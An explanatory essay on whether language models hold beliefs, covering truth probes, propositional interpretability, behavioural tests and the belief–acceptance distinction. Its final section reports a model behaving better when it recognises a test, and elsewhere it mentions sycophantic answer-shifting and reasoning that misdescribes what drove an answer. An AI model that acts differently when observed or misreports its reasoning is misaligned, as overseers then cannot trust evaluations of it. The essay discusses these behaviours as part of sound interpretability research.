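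Use is the hardest condition to test because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. An honest adviser and a liar, for example, both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, then shifting its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If that state works like a belief, the model might now recommend a newspaper instead.

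### Probes for truth

The first truth probes each relied on one condition. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and reported high accuracy. Their data contained no negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

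In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had used coherence to train a probe. It learned to give a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to about 1, without labels showing which was true. But properties other than truth can also divide such pairs neatly. For example, "A detective lives at 221B Baker Street" is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, and its negation is false in them. This probe, too, was unreliable when sentences contained negations.

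Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether a model uses a representation of truth. They found a candidate truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along that direction. The shift could make the model treat true statements as false, or false ones as true. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, but judging whether a sentence is true is a narrow task, and the result does not show that the model uses the same state when it gives advice or writes a program. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity.

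Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions: a general one, and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. In a simplified version, each direction holds either 1 or −1:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
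| Rome is the capital of France | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained on only the first two kinds of sentence cannot separate the directions, because they always agree on those sentences. If it weights them equally, every negated sentence scores zero and the probe does no better than chance, which fits the fall to around 50 per cent. A probe trained on all four kinds can find the general direction, which Bürger's team reported also works on new topics.

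Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find it odd that a system with beliefs would have a second truth direction that it might use in only a small share of cases. In the table, though, the second direction has a simple meaning, since its value is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". A system that judged "Paris is not the capital of France" by first judging "Paris is the capital of France" would need both values. Intervening on each direction separately could test whether models judge negated sentences this way.

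In 2025, Yuntai Bao and colleagues found consistent truth directions in some models but not others, and the directions were clearer in more capable models. Probes trained on simple statements often also worked on logical combinations and question answering. Friedman and Duede reviewed this work in May 2026 and found no consensus on whether such models have beliefs. Results are now fairly good for accuracy and coherence and mixed for uniformity, while use has hardly been tested outside true-or-false questions.

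### What a truth direction leaves out

Even a perfect truth probe would classify only the sentences a researcher thought to test. Chalmers has a more ambitious goal, *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He imagines a "thought logger" that would record these attitudes as they arise. An entry for a chess program might read "Goal: win this game", and the next "Judgement, 80 per cent: if I move my queen to f8, I will win".

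In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes and wants if we knew every physical fact about him. Chalmers sees this question as an early version of the project. Donald Davidson, who started that discussion, had let the interpreter use only behaviour as evidence, as Dennett later did. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network.

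Sparse autoencoders provide only part of what a thought logger needs, because most of what they find looks like concepts rather than whole propositions. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on combining concepts. They used one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country, to read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for the kinds of proposition that researchers have prepared for.

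Finding that a model represents something also doesn't show whether the model believes it or wants it. A model may represent the same war whether it expects the war or wants it. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. Models sometimes state goals in their written reasoning, but that reasoning often leaves out or misdescribes what led to the answer.

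Chalmers defines attitudes broadly enough that a thermostat can have a goal of 70 degrees. This avoids the objection that a machine without a mind cannot believe or want anything. It makes the project less controversial, but a log of a model's attitudes in this broad sense would not show that the model has beliefs in the sense that people do.

### Looking inside or testing more widely

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that behaviour alone cannot show that a model understands anything. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by human psychology and saw "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we also know that the child's brain is much like an adult's and that its abilities have the same evolutionary origin. We know nothing comparable about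 a language model, so the same test may not be enough to show that it understands.

Grzankowski also recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. The case shows that right answers can come from the wrong process. Investigators discovered this without looking inside Hans, by putting blinders on him, replacing his handler, and having him questioned by people who did not know the answers. The case therefore supports more varied tests of behaviour at least as well as it supports looking inside.

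Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They are confident that language models have the representations but unsure about the dispositions. In one experiment, an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers in a bargaining game if it had previously been the one receiving offers, which suggests some ability to take other players into account when planning. But a small change in wording can greatly change a model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models might still have beliefs if each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs, or if a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, leads the model to say things it does not believe.

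Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and propose varying four things: its training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it has available. They borrow an example from neuroscience, the study of weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied how the fish process signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that those signals were mainly for communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

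This is a good argument for letting behaviour guide the search for internal states, but a weaker one for doing without it, because what researchers discovered in the fish was itself a mechanism.

### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede's main challenge to truth probes is that a model might *accept* things without believing them. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this distinction in a 1992 paper. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding what to do. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what we accept can depend on what is at stake. An accepted statement may guide action, recur across subjects and fit with other accepted statements, so it could meet many of the conditions for belief.

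Suppose a model plans work for a city. It routes a delivery van around a bridge, as if the bridge were closed. But when it schedules a crane to lift steel over the same bridge, it first sends someone to check for traffic, as if the bridge were open. It seems to accept whichever assumption is safer for the job, without believing either.

One steady belief could also produce both decisions. Say the model is 80 per cent sure that the bridge is closed. A detour delays the van by 20 minutes, and running into a closed bridge delays it by 60. Trying the bridge therefore means an average delay of 0.8 × 60 = 48 minutes, so the detour is better. Checking for traffic also takes 20 minutes. If lifting steel over traffic is as bad as a delay of 10,000 minutes, skipping the check is as bad as an average delay of 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 minutes, so the check is better.

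Further behavioural tests can help distinguish these explanations. If the model is 80 per cent sure in both tasks, it should send the van over the bridge only when the detour takes more than 48 minutes, and skip the check only when the harm is equivalent to less than 100 minutes. An observer can vary the costs and see where each decision changes. If the model weighs the costs as stated and the two switching points imply different probabilities, no single degree of belief explains both. News that the bridge has reopened should also shift both points together.

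Internal data could show whether the two decisions depend on a common state. A researcher could look for a graded state that tracks how likely the bridge is to be closed, then change it during each task. If the model has one belief, both switching points should move, but if each task has its own state, changing one should not affect the other decision. Dennett could still attribute a single belief to a model whose separate states happened to agree. But an engineer who corrected the model's information for the van would need to know that the decision about the crane still depended on the old assumption.

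Friedman and Duede think existing probes are too coarse for this, and that designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. They are probably right about the probes, but the behavioural experiment would supply much of the data because it already varies the evidence and the stakes separately.

### When a model recognises a test

Friedman and Duede acknowledge that varied testing also has a weakness, because a model may change its behaviour when it detects that it is being observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example, since it misbehaved more often in tests when researchers suppressed the direction associated with recognising a test.

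Friedman and Duede want behavioural tests to be *severe*, meaning that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A test of good behaviour is not severe if a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass it. Adding more contexts helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests. Researchers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, but they need examples of its behaviour to work out which internal state to look for.

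Researchers can also use each kind of evidence to correct the other when a model seems to change its mind. Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that these shifts matter to anyone who deploys a model, whether or not the views are beliefs.

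Preventing the shift requires knowing what changed. The model might have come to a different view, it might have judged that the user wanted a different answer, or it might never have had a settled view. If researchers had a state that met the four conditions on settled questions, uniformity would give them some reason to trust it on a disputed one. The state should change with the answer if the model's view changed, but stay the same if the model was only giving the answer it judged the user wanted. If the state also stayed the same when the model's answers, plans and choices all changed in response to clear evidence, and pleasing a user could not explain the change, the researchers should conclude that they had not found the model's belief.
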